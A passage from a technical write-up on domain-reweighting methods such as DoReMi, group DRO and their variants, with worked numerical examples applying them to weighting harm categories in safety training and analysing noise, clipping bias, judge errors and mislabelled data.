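$$\min_\theta\max_{q\in\Delta_m}\sum_{g=1}^m q_g\big(L_g(\theta)-L_g(\theta_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

where $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ stands for the fixed parameters of the reference model. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch in which every domain is equally likely, whatever mixture the reference model learned from.
2. For each token, subtract the reference model's loss from the proxy model's loss, and replace any negative result with zero.
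3. Average these values over the tokens of each domain.
4. Apply the exponentiated gradient update to the domain weights, with these averages as the losses, and mix in a small fraction of the uniform mixture.
5. Update the proxy model on its loss under the new weights.

Xie and colleagues used a step size of 1 and a uniform fraction of 0.001, without much tuning. Suppose a domain has three tokens in the batch, with proxy losses of 2.0, 0.5 and 3.0 and reference losses of 1.0, 0.9 and 3.0. The differences are 1.0, −0.4 and 0. Clipping raises the −0.4 to 0, which biases the estimate upwards by changing the average from 0.20 to 0.33. The reference model influences only the weights, because its loss doesn't depend on $\theta$ and so drops out of the proxy model's gradient in the last step.

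The proxy model starts from random parameters, while the reference model is fully trained. With a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, an untrained model has a loss of roughly 12.5 on every domain. If the reference model's loss is 1.0 on code and 3.0 on web text, the first excess losses are 11.5 and 9.5. The earliest updates therefore favour the most predictable domain, and the weights become informative only after the proxy model has learned something. This may partly explain why Xie and colleagues saw some domains start with very high weights and lose most of that weight within 50,000 steps.

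The weights can also move quickly later in training. With 22 domains, the uniform fraction keeps each weight above about 0.000045. A domain at that floor whose excess loss is 0.1 higher than that of the highest-weighted domain catches up in about 100 of the run's 200,000 updates. A domain with an average weight of 0.6 could therefore have held 60% of the weight throughout, or been the worst domain for 60% of the time.

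Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, found that DoReMi's weights oscillated sharply throughout training. They blame noisy loss estimates in runs that go through the data only once, and argue that a stable average can require most of the corpus. The weights in Xie and colleagues' own plots look steadier after the first 50,000 steps, but the plots show smoothed weights. To reduce the oscillation, Yuan and colleagues propose a competing method that draws the weights from a learned probability distribution.

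### The experiment on The Pile

In 2023, Xie and colleagues used a reference model and a proxy model, each with 280 million parameters, to set the domain weights for training a model with 8 billion parameters. They compared it with a model of the same size trained for the same number of steps on The Pile's default mixture. They tested both models on five sets of questions and text completions, with one worked example in each prompt and credit only for an exact answer.

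Average accuracy rose from 20.0% to 26.6%, a gain of 6.5 points before rounding. The model reached the default mixture's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000, about 2.6 times fewer. Accuracy improved on all five tests, including trivia questions (from 24.6% to 34.9%) and predicting the last word of a passage (from 20.1% to 29.2%).

The two small runs took 8% of the computation of the large one. *DomainPilot* puts DoReMi's total computation at three times that of ordinary training, which would be right only if all three models were the same size.

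The table shows the weights of nine of the 22 domains, along with those from a second run in which the reference and proxy models had 1 billion parameters.

| Domain | Default (%) | 280M proxy (%) | 1B proxy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web crawl) | 11.2 | 60.6 | 12.0 |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 12.5 | 10.2 | 32.9 |
| Wikipedia | 9.2 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| PubMed abstracts | 8.5 | 1.1 | 14.6 |
| PubMed Central (medical papers) | 10.7 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
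| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 10.5 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| GitHub (code) | 4.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Philosophy papers | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.6 |

With the smaller proxy, the web crawl went from 11% of the data to 61%, and ArXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. Perplexity still improved in every domain, including those that lost most of their data. The 8-billion-parameter model's loss on ArXiv fell from 1.64 to 1.38, even though it trained on about one twenty-ninth as much ArXiv text.

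Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable domains need few examples because a model learns them quickly. They think very unpredictable domains also need few, because their tokens are distributed almost uniformly, which is close to what an untrained model already predicts. Training can then use more examples from the domains in between, and what the model learns there may carry over to the rest.

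The DoReMi paper illustrates the idea with three invented domains and a vocabulary of three tokens. The first domain always produces the same token, the second produces the tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third produces all three equally often. The model starts by assuming that all tokens are equally likely, so it is already right about the third domain, and training on a finite sample can only move its estimates away from the correct values. DoReMi gave the domains weights of 0.39, 0.61 and 0. Under the paper's formula for the squared error in the estimated probabilities, dividing 500 examples according to these weights instead of equally lowers the error on the second domain from about 0.0027 to 0.0015 and on the third from 0.0040 to zero. The error on the first domain, already tiny, also falls slightly.

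This shows that reweighting can help every domain at once, but it explains the results on The Pile poorly. No real domain consists of uniformly random tokens, and web text gained the most weight even though it is among the less predictable kinds of text. The results are probably due more to the model applying what it learned from the web crawl to other domains.

The reported losses are also hard to reconcile with the case for excess loss, which depends on differences in how predictable domains are. Code and mathematics problems are normally much easier to predict than emails or web pages, but on the default mixture, the 8-billion-parameter model's losses on all 22 domains lie between 1.58 and 1.71.

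### How much the result depends on the reference and proxy models

Xie and colleagues tested the two parts of excess loss separately. One version of the update used only the proxy model's loss, which favours the hardest domains, and the other used only the negative of the reference model's loss, which favours the easiest. They then trained a 280-million-parameter model on each set of domain weights.

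| Weights | Average loss | Worst-domain loss | Domains better than default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default mixture | 2.32 | 2.39 | – |
| Excess loss | 2.13 | 2.19 | 22 of 22 |
| Proxy loss only (hardest) | 2.62 | 2.66 | 0 of 22 |
| Reference loss only (easiest) | 4.18 | 4.27 | 0 of 22 |

Prioritizing the hardest domains worsened performance even on the worst domain, which agrees with what Oren and colleagues found when they removed their baseline. Prioritizing the easiest domains produced a far poorer model, possibly because the reference model's losses never change. The same domain then has the best score at every step and accumulates nearly all the weight, however well the proxy model has learned it. Excess loss corrects this by including the proxy model's loss, which falls as the proxy model learns the domain.

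The excess-loss weights differed greatly between two runs. The 1-billion-parameter proxy gave the most weight to OpenWebText2 and left the web crawl close to its default share. The combined share of these two collections of web pages also differed, at 71% in one run and 45% in the other, and PubMed abstracts received 1.1% and 14.6%, respectively. Xie and colleagues suggest that there may be several locally optimal mixtures.

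Both mixtures improved the 8-billion-parameter model in every domain. Its average accuracy was 26.6% with the mixture from the 280-million-parameter proxy and 22.4% with the mixture from the 1-billion-parameter proxy. Mixtures from proxies of 70 million and 150 million parameters gave 21.1% and 22.5%. The well-known gain of 6.5 points is the best of these four results, and the other three gains are between 1.1 and 2.5 points. All four are measured against The Pile's default weights, not a uniform mixture.

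The larger proxy did worse in all 22 domains than a model of the same size trained on the default mixture, but the main model trained with the proxy's domain weights beat that baseline in 19 of them. Xie and colleagues suspect that the loss weighting they used for the proxy works less well than the resampling they used for the main model. A domain's weight can change with the size of the proxy, so a safety team that ran the same procedure on harm categories with two sizes of proxy might find that a different category needed most of the training each time.

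Iterated DoReMi changes the reference model more directly, by training a new one each round on the mixture given by the previous round's averaged weights. It stops when no weight changes by more than 0.001. On the dataset used for Google's GLaM model, Xie and colleagues started from a uniform mixture and needed three rounds. Between the first and second rounds, the share of conversations rose from 10% to 22%, while forums fell from 16% to 4% and news from 10% to 2%.

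An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the first round's weights was about as accurate as one trained on the uniform mixture. With the second round's weights, it matched a model trained on a mixture that GLaM's developers had tuned on downstream tasks. For 280-million-parameter models, however, the second round was slightly worse than the first. When the weights stop changing, the reference model and the mixture are consistent with each other, but both could still neglect the same domain.

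### Shared and specialist references for harm categories

Suppose a developer applies excess loss to two harm categories, A and B. The model in training has a loss of 0.7 on A and 2.0 on B. A shared reference model, trained on both categories, has losses of 0.4 and 2.0. The table compares the shared reference model with specialist models, each trained on only one category, under two assumptions about the lowest achievable loss on B.

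| | Model's loss | Shared reference | Excess over shared | Specialist | Excess over specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category A | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Category B, if 0.5 is achievable | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Category B, if 1.9 is achievable | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

With the shared reference, B has no excess loss, so the worst-group objective puts all the weight on A. If a loss of 0.5 is achievable on B, this is the wrong choice, and using raw loss would have correctly favored B. Using specialist references also shifts the weight to B, because B's excess loss is then five times A's. Starting from equal weights, with a step size of 1 and constant losses, ten updates give A 95% of the weight under the shared reference and B more than 99.9% under the specialists. If the lowest achievable loss on B is 1.9, A has more room to improve, and both the shared reference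 and the specialists favor A.

The shared reference gives the same excess loss in both cases. Writing $L_g^*$ for the lowest achievable loss on group $g$ shows why:

$$L_g(\theta)-L_g(\theta_{\text{ref}})=\big(L_g(\theta)-L_g^*\big)-\big(L_g(\theta_{\text{ref}})-L_g^*\big).$$

Excess loss is how far the model's loss is above the best achievable loss, minus the same gap for the reference model. If the best achievable loss on B is 0.5, both gaps are 1.5 and the excess loss is zero. According to Xie and colleagues, a low excess loss means that the data may be too noisy to learn or that the proxy model has already learned them. It can also mean that the reference model failed to learn them.

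That failure is most likely in small groups, because they contribute little to the average loss on which the reference model is trained. If B supplies 20 of 2,000 refusals, the reference model may barely improve on it. DoReMi's proxy model, which samples every group equally often, might then reduce its loss on B from 2.0 to 1.2. This would show that B is learnable, but most of the token differences would be negative and clipped to zero, so B would lose weight to any group with a larger excess. Another round could worsen the problem, because the next reference model would train on even less of B.

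This didn't happen to the small domains of The Pile. All eight domains with a default share below 1% gained weight with the 280-million-parameter proxy, and five of the eight did with the larger proxy. But The Pile is so large that even its smallest domain gave the reference model roughly 280 million tokens, far more text than a few dozen refusals. A developer with small harm categories could train the shared reference model on a uniform mixture, which would narrow the gap without training a specialist for each category.

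Training specialists takes less extra computation than their number suggests. In *AutoMixAlign*, Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025) train one specialist per task for preference training. They note that the specialists together take as many updates as one model trained on all the tasks, and that developers can train them in parallel.

Specialists can also set a misleading benchmark. A large model trained on 20 refusals may memorise them and reach a loss of 0.01. B would then have an excess loss of 1.99 even if the best loss on new prompts were 1.9, and the weight would move from A to B for almost no gain. Using holdout data, as Mindermann and colleagues do, would avoid this error, but a small category has few examples to spare. A specialist that doesn't memorise can instead set the benchmark loss too high, because it learns nothing from related categories and may do worse on B than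 a shared model could.

A specialist trained only on refusals can also reach a low loss by refusing everything. The shared model has to answer harmless questions too, so it may never match that loss. Category B's excess loss would then stay positive, and the category would keep gaining weight even after the model had done as well as it could.

A reference model cannot correct flaws in the training examples. If half of the example answers about self-harm are flat refusals and half are supportive conversations, and nothing in the prompts predicts which kind will appear, even a well-trained specialist will have a high loss. The excess loss will therefore be small, which is correct, since more weight on these examples would achieve little. But the model's replies could still be unsafe, and the developer would need better examples for the category.

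### Estimating the gap without a reference model

He and colleagues' method, ExcessMTL, estimates each group's distance from its best loss using the gradient. Suppose a group's loss depends on one parameter and has the form

$$L(\theta)=c+\tfrac12 h(\theta-\theta^*)^2,$$

where $c$ is the loss that training can't remove, $\theta^*$ is the best parameter value and $h$ is the curvature. The gradient is $v=h(\theta-\theta^*)$, so

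$$\frac{v^2}{2h}=\tfrac12 h(\theta-\theta^*)^2=L(\theta)-c.$$

The gradient and the curvature give the exact excess loss, and the unknown $c$ drops out. With many parameters the corresponding estimate is $\tfrac12 v^\top H^{-1}v$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. That matrix is far too large to compute for a neural network. He and colleagues replace it with a running record of past gradients and drop the factor of one half, so that the estimate at step $t$ is

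$$\sum_j \frac{\big(v_j^{(t)}\big)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\big(v_j^{(\tau)}\big)^2}},$$

where $j$ runs over the parameters. The exponentiated gradient update then uses this number in place of the loss.

In the example where a loss of 0.5 is achievable on B, this method could find the problem without a specialist. If B's loss is 2.0 only because B has had little weight, its gradient is probably still large, and B will gain weight. But if the model is on a plateau or in a poor local minimum for B, the gradient is close to zero and B appears to have no room to improve. The method also needs a separate gradient for every group at every step.

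The estimates are correct only up to a constant factor, which can differ between groups. When tasks are on different scales, He and colleagues divide each estimate by its initial value. Suppose A's excess loss has fallen from 0.4 to 0.3 and B's from 3.0 to 1.5. The ratios are 0.75 and 0.5, so A gets more weight even though B's excess loss is still five times as large.

He and colleagues tested ExcessMTL on image tasks by replacing some of the labels in one task with random ones. In one experiment, each picture contained two handwritten digits, and the labels of one digit were noisy. With 80% noise, group DRO quickly moved most of the weight to the noisy digit and accuracy on the clean one suffered, while ExcessMTL gave most of the weight to the clean digit. A uniform mixture performed almost as well as ExcessMTL here, but was clearly worse on a harder set of 15,500 photographs and drawings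 of household and office objects.

On that harder set, they also tried a method that chooses its weights using a clean validation set. It still performed poorly at high noise levels, because the model kept training on the bad labels. Measuring losses on well-labelled held-out prompts may therefore not be enough to protect a safety model from a badly labelled category. None of these experiments involved a language model.

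*Adaptive Data Optimization* (2024) estimates the lowest loss from the shape of each domain's learning curve. During training it fits

$$\hat L_g(n)=\varepsilon_g+\beta_g n^{-\alpha_g},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples so far and $\varepsilon_g$ is the loss that would remain after unlimited training. The slope of this curve is $-\alpha_g(\hat L_g(n)-\varepsilon_g)/n$, so the expected gain from the next example depends on the remaining gap and on how fast the domain is improving. No second model is necessary. But if the loss on category B has stayed at 2.0 because the category has had almost no weight, the fitted curve is flat, $\varepsilon_g$ comes out near 2.0, and B appears to have no room to improve, just as it did under the shared reference.

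Extrapolating such curves is risky even when the model is learning a domain normally. Yuan and colleagues fitted power laws to losses on StackExchange and HackerNews, two of The Pile's domains, in small training runs. With ten times as much data, the actual losses differed clearly from the predictions, and the ranking of some domains reversed. *Adaptive Data Optimization* fits its curves during the run, which should reduce this error, but $\varepsilon_g$ is still extrapolated far beyond the training the model has had.

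## How each group's loss is estimated

The exponentiated gradient update uses one number per group, and in safety training a developer can choose what that number measures. It can be the token-level loss on a written refusal, the preference loss on a pair of responses, or the rate at which a judge labels the model's responses to test prompts unsafe. Which harm category is worst can depend on the measure, and each measure is estimated from limited data.

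### Signals that rank categories differently

Suppose a model complies with 30% of fraud requests and gives unsafe replies to 5% of prompts about self-harm. The example answer to every fraud request is the same 20-token refusal. The model starts that refusal 70% of the time, and the remaining words are easy to predict once it has started, so the loss on fraud is low. The example answers on self-harm are supportive replies of about 150 tokens. Their wording varies, which keeps the loss high even though 95% of the model's own replies are safe.

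The developer also has preference pairs and uses DPO with β = 0.1. The starting policy complied with almost every fraud request, and training has raised the log-probability of the refusal relative to the harmful answer by 20. On self-harm, the starting policy was already mostly safe, and training has raised this difference by only 1.

| Signal | Fraud | Self-harm | Fraud's weight after ten updates |
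|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token loss on the written answer | 0.04 | 1.00 | under 0.1% |
| Preference loss | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| Unsafe-response rate | 30% | 5% | 92% |

The last column gives the weights reached from equal starting weights, with a step size of 1 and constant losses. With either training loss, nearly all the weight goes to self-harm, although the model fails six times as often on fraud.

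The token loss is misleading because most of it reflects wording. Complying 30% of the time adds about 0.36 to the loss on the refusal's first token, or 0.018 per token over the whole refusal. In a 150-token answer, the same failure rate would add only 0.0024 per token. Using excess loss would remove most of self-harm's apparent disadvantage. But if the model were 0.02 per token worse than the reference at wording supportive replies, that would still add more loss than the fraud failures do.

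The preference loss can mislead for another reason. It measures how far the model has moved from the starting policy on a pair, so before training it equals log 2, about 0.69, on every pair, however safe the starting policy is. It also depends on response length, because DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole response. If training raises the preferred answer's log-probability by 0.05 per token and leaves the other answer's unchanged, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.64 for a 20-token answer and to 0.31 for a 200-token one. The preference loss can therefore make categories with long answers look better than they are, while a summed token loss can make them look worse.

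The unsafe-response rate is closest to what the developer cares about. It has no useful gradient, but the group weight update needs only a number, so the model can still train on refusals or pairs while the judge's results set the group weights. When measured on held-out prompts, the rate also stays informative after the model has memorised its training data. The drawbacks are the extra work of generating and judging responses throughout training, the small number of test prompts, and the judge's mistakes.

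Pretraining has a similar problem. According to *DomainPilot*, a high loss on an example can reflect novelty, noise, a difficult domain or the instability of losses on short texts.

### The same mismatch in speech recognition

In speech recognition, researchers can compare a group's training loss directly with its error rate. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) trained multilingual speech recognisers with one group per language. They found that group DRO gave a large weight to Spanish, one of the best-recognised languages, because many of the Spanish recordings were long.

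The cause is the training loss, connectionist temporal classification (CTC). The model outputs a character or a blank for each short slice of audio, and many different sequences $Z$ of these outputs collapse to the same transcript $Y$. The loss is

$$-\log \sum_{Z\in A(X,Y)}\ \prod_{d=1}^{D} p(z_d\mid X),$$

where $X$ is the recording, $D$ is its number of slices and $A(X,Y)$ is the set of sequences that give the right transcript. A longer recording multiplies more probabilities together. It also has more valid sequences, but their number usually grows too slowly to compensate, so the loss rises with length.

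Dividing each loss by length didn't help when Bartelds and colleagues tried it with group DRO on one set of six languages. The worst language's character error rate was 60.8% with ordinary training and 86.6% with group DRO. It rose to 91.5% when they divided by the length of the audio, and to 170.7% when they divided by the length of the transcript. (The rate can exceed 100% because inserted characters count as errors.) They explain that the division also shrinks the gradients from long recordings, which carry the most information. Using the divided loss only to set the weights would avoid this.

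CTC-DRO makes two changes. It builds each batch from a single language with about 50 seconds of audio in total, and updates the weights using the summed loss of the batch, so that every language's number covers the same amount of speech. It also replaces the exponentiated gradient update with

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\exp\!\big(\eta L_g/(q_g+\alpha)\big)}{\sum_h q_h\exp\!\big(\eta L_h/(q_h+\alpha)\big)},$$

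where $\alpha$ controls the amount of smoothing. Dividing by the current weight slows the growth of groups that already have a lot. If the losses stay constant, the weights settle where $q_g+\alpha$ is proportional to $L_g$ (apart from groups whose weight falls to zero). With losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 on fraud, hate and weapons and $\alpha=0.1$, that gives weights of 0.03, 0.29 and 0.68, whereas the standard update would eventually give weapons everything. At $\alpha=1$, the smoothed update would too.

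Bartelds and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained speech models, MMS and XLS-R, on five sets of six languages with an hour of speech per language. They repeated two of the sets with all the available data, which makes 14 comparisons. The table shows four of them.

| Worst language and model | Ordinary: worst / average (%) | Group DRO: worst / average (%) | CTC-DRO: worst / average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
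| Min Nan, MMS | 60.8 / 23.4 | 86.6 / 30.5 | 56.8 / 22.9 |
| Khmer, XLS-R | 33.2 / 17.0 | 38.0 / 25.1 | 32.2 / 17.7 |
| Japanese, XLS-R | 114.8 / 29.9 | 92.9 / 36.8 | 71.5 / 23.8 |
| Cantonese, XLS-R, all data | 97.2 / 28.0 | 102.9 / 44.0 | 51.4 / 18.8 |

Group DRO raised the worst language's error in seven of the 14 comparisons and the average error in all of them. CTC-DRO lowered the worst language's error in every comparison. However, these results come from single runs, and Bartelds and colleagues selected the reported CTC-DRO and group DRO models by their worst-language error on development data, which gave both methods some advantage over ordinary training. When they repeated two of the sets with four random seeds, XLS-R still improved greatly on the set with Min Nan, where its worst-language error fell from 76.4% to 58.6% on average. On the set with Khmer, MMS improved by only 0.7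 points and XLS-R got 1.5 points worse, so the small gains may be noise.

On the set with Japanese, removing the length-matched batches raised XLS-R's worst-language error from 71.5% to 115.2%, and removing the smoothing instead raised it to 194.2%. But smoothing can only reduce the effect of a misleading loss. In the fraud and self-harm example, even the strongest smoothing ($\alpha=0$) would make the weights proportional to the token losses, so fraud would get less than 4% of the total weight.

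### Noise from small samples

Suppose a developer tests each category on $n$ prompts, and a category's true unsafe-response rate is $p$. If the prompts are independent, the standard error of the measured rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With ten prompts and a true rate of 10%, the standard error is about 9.5 percentage points, almost as large as the rate. Reducing it to one point would take 900 prompts.

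A method based on the worst category is especially sensitive to this noise. If twelve categories all have a true rate of unsafe responses of 10% and the developer tests each on ten prompts, there is a 58% chance that at least one category shows three or more unsafe responses. That category's measured rate would be at least 30%, and it would gain weight even though it is no worse than the others.

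The exponential adds a bias of its own. Suppose the estimated loss is the true loss $L_g$ plus Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\exp\!\big(\eta(L_g+\varepsilon)\big)\big]=\exp(\eta L_g)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta^2s^2}{2}\Big).$$

An overestimate of a group's loss raises its weight by more than an equal underestimate lowers it, so each update multiplies the group's expected weight, before normalisation, by an extra $\exp(\eta^2s^2/2)$. With a step size of 1 and ten fresh prompts per update, this factor is only 1.0045, but over 1,000 updates it compounds to about 90. For a category tested on 1,000 prompts per update, it would compound to about 1.05 over the same number of updates. The exponent grows with the square of the step size, so at a step size of 10, the category with ten prompts would get a factor of 1.57 at every update.

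That average comes mostly from a few runs with very large weights. In half of all runs, the noise lowers the unnormalised weight. After 1,000 updates at a step size of 1, the noise in the log-weight has a standard deviation of 3, so a small category's weight could easily be 20 times too high or too low. A real difference between categories eventually exceeds this noise. If one category's true rate is one percentage point higher, its log-weight gains 10 over the same 1,000 updates.

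This depends on drawing fresh prompts. If the developer tests the same ten prompts at every update, much of the error repeats, and the algorithm treats it as a real difference. Sampling several responses to each prompt reduces the randomness in the model's answers but doesn't make the ten prompts more representative of fraud.

Panaganti and colleagues smooth the loss of each group with a moving average,

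$$S_t=(1-\beta)S_{t-1}+\beta\,\bar\ell_t,$$

where $\bar\ell_t$ is the group's mean loss in the current batch and $\beta$ here is the weight on the newest batch. With $\beta=0.1$ and independent errors, the standard error of 9.5 points would fall to about 2.2. They use the mean loss and not the total so that common groups don't gain weight merely by being common. Their groups are levels of difficulty in mathematics problems, and a problem changes group only when its average success rate crosses the boundary by a set margin, which stops problems from moving back and forth because of noise.

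Smoothing works best when the weights depend only on the current average. If the update instead accumulates the smoothed losses, each batch's error still counts almost in full, spread over more steps. The weights then change less abruptly but build up nearly as much noise over many updates. Panaganti and colleagues' full method raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by a relative 9% to 13% across three model sizes, but that gain comes from the whole reweighting scheme, not just the smoothing.

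### The bias from clipping

DoReMi subtracts the reference model's loss from the proxy model's loss on each token, then replaces negative differences with zero before averaging. Suppose the proxy model's loss is 1 higher than the reference model's on half the tokens of a category and 1 lower on the other half. The two models have the same average loss, but DoReMi's average difference is 0.5 because the negative differences count as zero.

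The size of this bias depends on how much the differences vary. If they follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the clipped average is about $0.4s$. A category with $s = 1$ would then score 0.40, even though the models are equally good on average. It would rank above a category where the proxy model is worse by exactly 0.3 on every token. Categories with varied answers probably have more variable differences, so clipping is likely to make them look worse than they are. Unlike sampling noise, this bias doesn't shrink with more data.

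Clipping the category's average instead of each token would largely remove the bias, reducing it from $0.4s$ to $0.04s$ with 100 independent tokens. The update doesn't need clipping to produce valid weights, because exponentials are always positive. *ProMix* (2026), which adapts DoReMi to choose training data for robots, lets a group's excess loss go below zero when the proxy model has a lower loss than the reference.

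Token-level clipping has one advantage for refusals. Suppose the loss of the model in training is 2 higher than the reference model's on the first token of a 20-token refusal, where the model decides whether to comply, and 0.2 lower on each of the other 19. The plain average difference is −0.09, which suggests that the model in training is ahead. Clipping sets the negative differences to zero, so the average becomes 0.10 and the failure is still visible. Measuring the loss only on the opening tokens would avoid both problems, provided the model does decide whether to refuse there.

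### Two remedies for unstable weights

Bayesian domain reweighting is the method that Yuan and colleagues propose to steady DoReMi's weights. At each step:

1. The method measures the model's loss on a small batch from every domain.
2. A small neural network turns these losses into the parameters of Gamma distributions, and the method draws one positive number per domain from them.
3. Those numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of weights that sum to one. The method draws the mixture weights from it.
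4. The model trains on a batch with that mixture.
5. The method adjusts the small network to lower the model's loss on a validation set, with a penalty for moving far from a uniform distribution over mixtures.

The final mixture is the mean of the learned distribution, so no single noisy batch determines it. Yuan and colleagues used a 1-million-parameter model to find mixtures of 17 domains from The Pile, then trained 1-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens with each mixture. Average accuracy on 13 tests was 48.50% with their method, 47.94% with DoReMi's mixture and 45.75% with human-chosen weights. Training on the web crawl alone gave 47.83%, close to DoReMi's score. In a second experiment, centred on code and company emails, the scores were 38.35% and 38.18%.

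Accuracy differences this small could easily be noise, but the search used only about one eighty-seventh as much computation as DoReMi's in the first experiment. The method lowers the average loss on the validation set and doesn't protect the worst group. Yuan and colleagues drew that set from the web crawl, which received 59% of the weight. When they removed the probability distribution and learned the weights directly, the weights oscillated and the crawl received nearly all the weight. A safety team using this method would have to include the harms it wanted to protect against in the validation set, and a rare harm would still count for little in the average.

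Orlovic, Tonin and Cevher, in *Optimistic Online Learning for Data Mixture Optimization*, keep DoReMi's worst-group objective and change only the weight update. Their version, Optimistic DoReMi, predicts the next excess loss from the two most recent estimates and uses the prediction in the update. In Optimistic Hedge, the algorithm that inspired it, the prediction continues the latest trend:

$$\hat L_{t+1}=L_t+(L_t-L_{t-1})=2L_t-L_{t-1}.$$

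If the loss on weapons has just fallen from 0.6 to 0.5, the update uses 0.4, so the weight on weapons starts to fall before another category's loss is clearly higher. This can reduce the oscillation that occurs when the model and the weights repeatedly overcorrect in response to each other. Orlovic and colleagues report more stable and more accurate mixtures than DoReMi's on The Pile and on SlimPajama, another public text collection.

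Optimism doesn't average out sampling noise. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the prediction's standard error is $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2, times that of a single estimate. Over many updates, most of the extra terms cancel, leaving the ordinary sum of losses with the latest one counted roughly twice. The method should therefore help most when training dynamics cause the oscillation and least when small samples do.

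Cao and colleagues tested a related method that trains the model with weights extrapolated from their recent change and penalizes moving away from equal weights. They continued the pretraining of a 1.3-billion-parameter model and compared their update with a DoReMi-style one. After 92.4 million tokens, average accuracy on 11 tests was 49.87% with their update and 48.91% with the DoReMi-style one. About two thirds of that gap came from one test of yes-or-no questions, where their update scored 63.64%, compared with 56.39%. The run was also very short for pretraining, and they present it as a preliminary check of their theory.

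### Judges that err more in some categories

Let $a$ be the share of unsafe responses that a judge passes as safe and $b$ the share of safe responses that it flags. If the true unsafe-response rate is $p$, the judge reports on average

$$r=(1-a)\,p+b\,(1-p).$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same in every category, the categories keep their order but the gaps between them shrink. At the error rates that Maple and colleagues measured on attacked prompts (16.4% and 37.9%), a true difference of 10 points would appear as 4.6 points.

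If the judge's error rates differ between categories, they can reverse the categories' ranking by unsafe rate. Suppose the judge misses 16.4% of unsafe responses about both fraud and self-harm, but wrongly flags 5% of safe responses about fraud and 15% of safe responses about self-harm. If the true unsafe rates are 10% for fraud and 5% for self-harm, the judge reports 12.9% for fraud and 18.4% for self-harm. False alarms matter more than misses here because most responses are safe. When the true rate is 10%, ten extra points of false alarms raise the reported rate by nine points, while ten extra points of misses lower it by one.

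False alarms also add to the measured loss, and making the model safer can't remove that part. Even a perfectly safe model would score 15% on self-harm, so the category would keep gaining weight after fraud had fallen below 15%. The model could still lower its score by replacing supportive replies with flat refusals, because the MLCommons judge counts a clear refusal as safe. The extra weight could then make the model less helpful to people in distress without making it safer.

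A developer who knew the judge's error rates in each category could correct for them with

$$p=\frac{r-b}{1-a-b}.$$

For self-harm, the correction turns the reported 18.4% back into 5%. It also magnifies sampling noise, by a factor of about 1.5 here and 2.2 at the MLCommons error rates. Estimating $a$ and $b$ separately for each category takes many human labels. Maple and colleagues had 859 labelled responses, but these came from only 15 original prompts, little more than one for each of their eleven categories. They warn that the judge's error may vary between hazards, attacks and models.

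The human labels are uncertain as well. Nine reviewers labelled the same 40 responses. Reliability was 0.88 on whether a response was unsafe, but only 0.63 on whether it gave practical help and 0.54 on whether it treated the harmful act as acceptable. One person labelled all the remaining responses.

### Mislabelled training data

Errors in the training examples can be more harmful than errors in the judge, because the model learns from them. Suppose 10% of the example answers in a weapons category are harmful answers that someone mistakenly marked as good, and nothing in the prompts shows which ones. The model currently complies with 2% of weapons requests. Counting only the choice between refusing and complying, its loss on this category is

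$$-0.9\log 0.98-0.1\log 0.02\approx 0.41.$$

In a correctly labelled fraud category, the model complies with 20% of requests and has a loss of $-\log 0.8\approx 0.22$. A worst-group method would move weight to weapons, the much safer category. The model's lowest possible loss on weapons is 0.33, which it would reach by complying with 10% of requests. The extra training would lower the worst-group loss by making the model five times as likely to help with weapons.

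Using excess loss would help in this case. If the reference model had the lowest possible loss in each category, the excess would be 0.08 on weapons and 0.22 on fraud, so the weight would correctly go to fraud. But the weapons examples would still push the model towards complying 10% of the time, though with less weight.

Setting the weights by unsafe-response rate would also favour fraud at first, because its rate is 20% and the rate for weapons is 2%. As the fraud rate fell, however, the bad examples could raise the weapons rate towards 10%. Once the fraud rate was below the weapons rate, weapons would gain weight, and more training on the same examples would keep its rate near 10%. If a category's unsafe-response rate stays high or rises as it gains weight, its labels are therefore worth checking before further training on it.

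Cao and colleagues proved a guarantee for a single neuron that allows for arbitrary label errors within each group, but its error bound grows with the best possible neuron's loss on its worst group. If one group's labels are bad enough to make that loss large, the guarantee becomes weak for all groups, including those with correct labels.

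## How the boundaries of groups decide which harms are seen

The adversary in group-robust training can raise the weight only of groups that someone has defined. Suppose a safety dataset has an illegal-activity category with 900 prompts about theft and 100 about fraud. The model gives unsafe responses to 2% of the theft prompts and 30% of the fraud prompts, so the category's overall rate is 4.8%. A hate category has a rate of 8%, so it is the worst group. If the weights start equal and are updated ten times using these rates and a step size of 1, hate gets 58% of the weight and illegal activity gets 42%. Fraud prompts make up a tenth of illegal activity, so they get about 4% of the total weight.

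If the developer makes theft and fraud separate categories, fraud becomes the worst group. The same ten updates then put 85% of the weight on fraud, 9% on hate and 5% on theft, although the model and the prompts have not changed.

### Splitting and merging groups

Suppose group $g$ consists of parts $k$ that don't overlap, and part $k$ makes up a share $s_k$ of the group. The group's loss is a weighted average of the losses on its parts, so it can't exceed the largest of them:

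$$L_g=\sum_k s_k L_{g,k}\ \le\ \max_k L_{g,k}.$$

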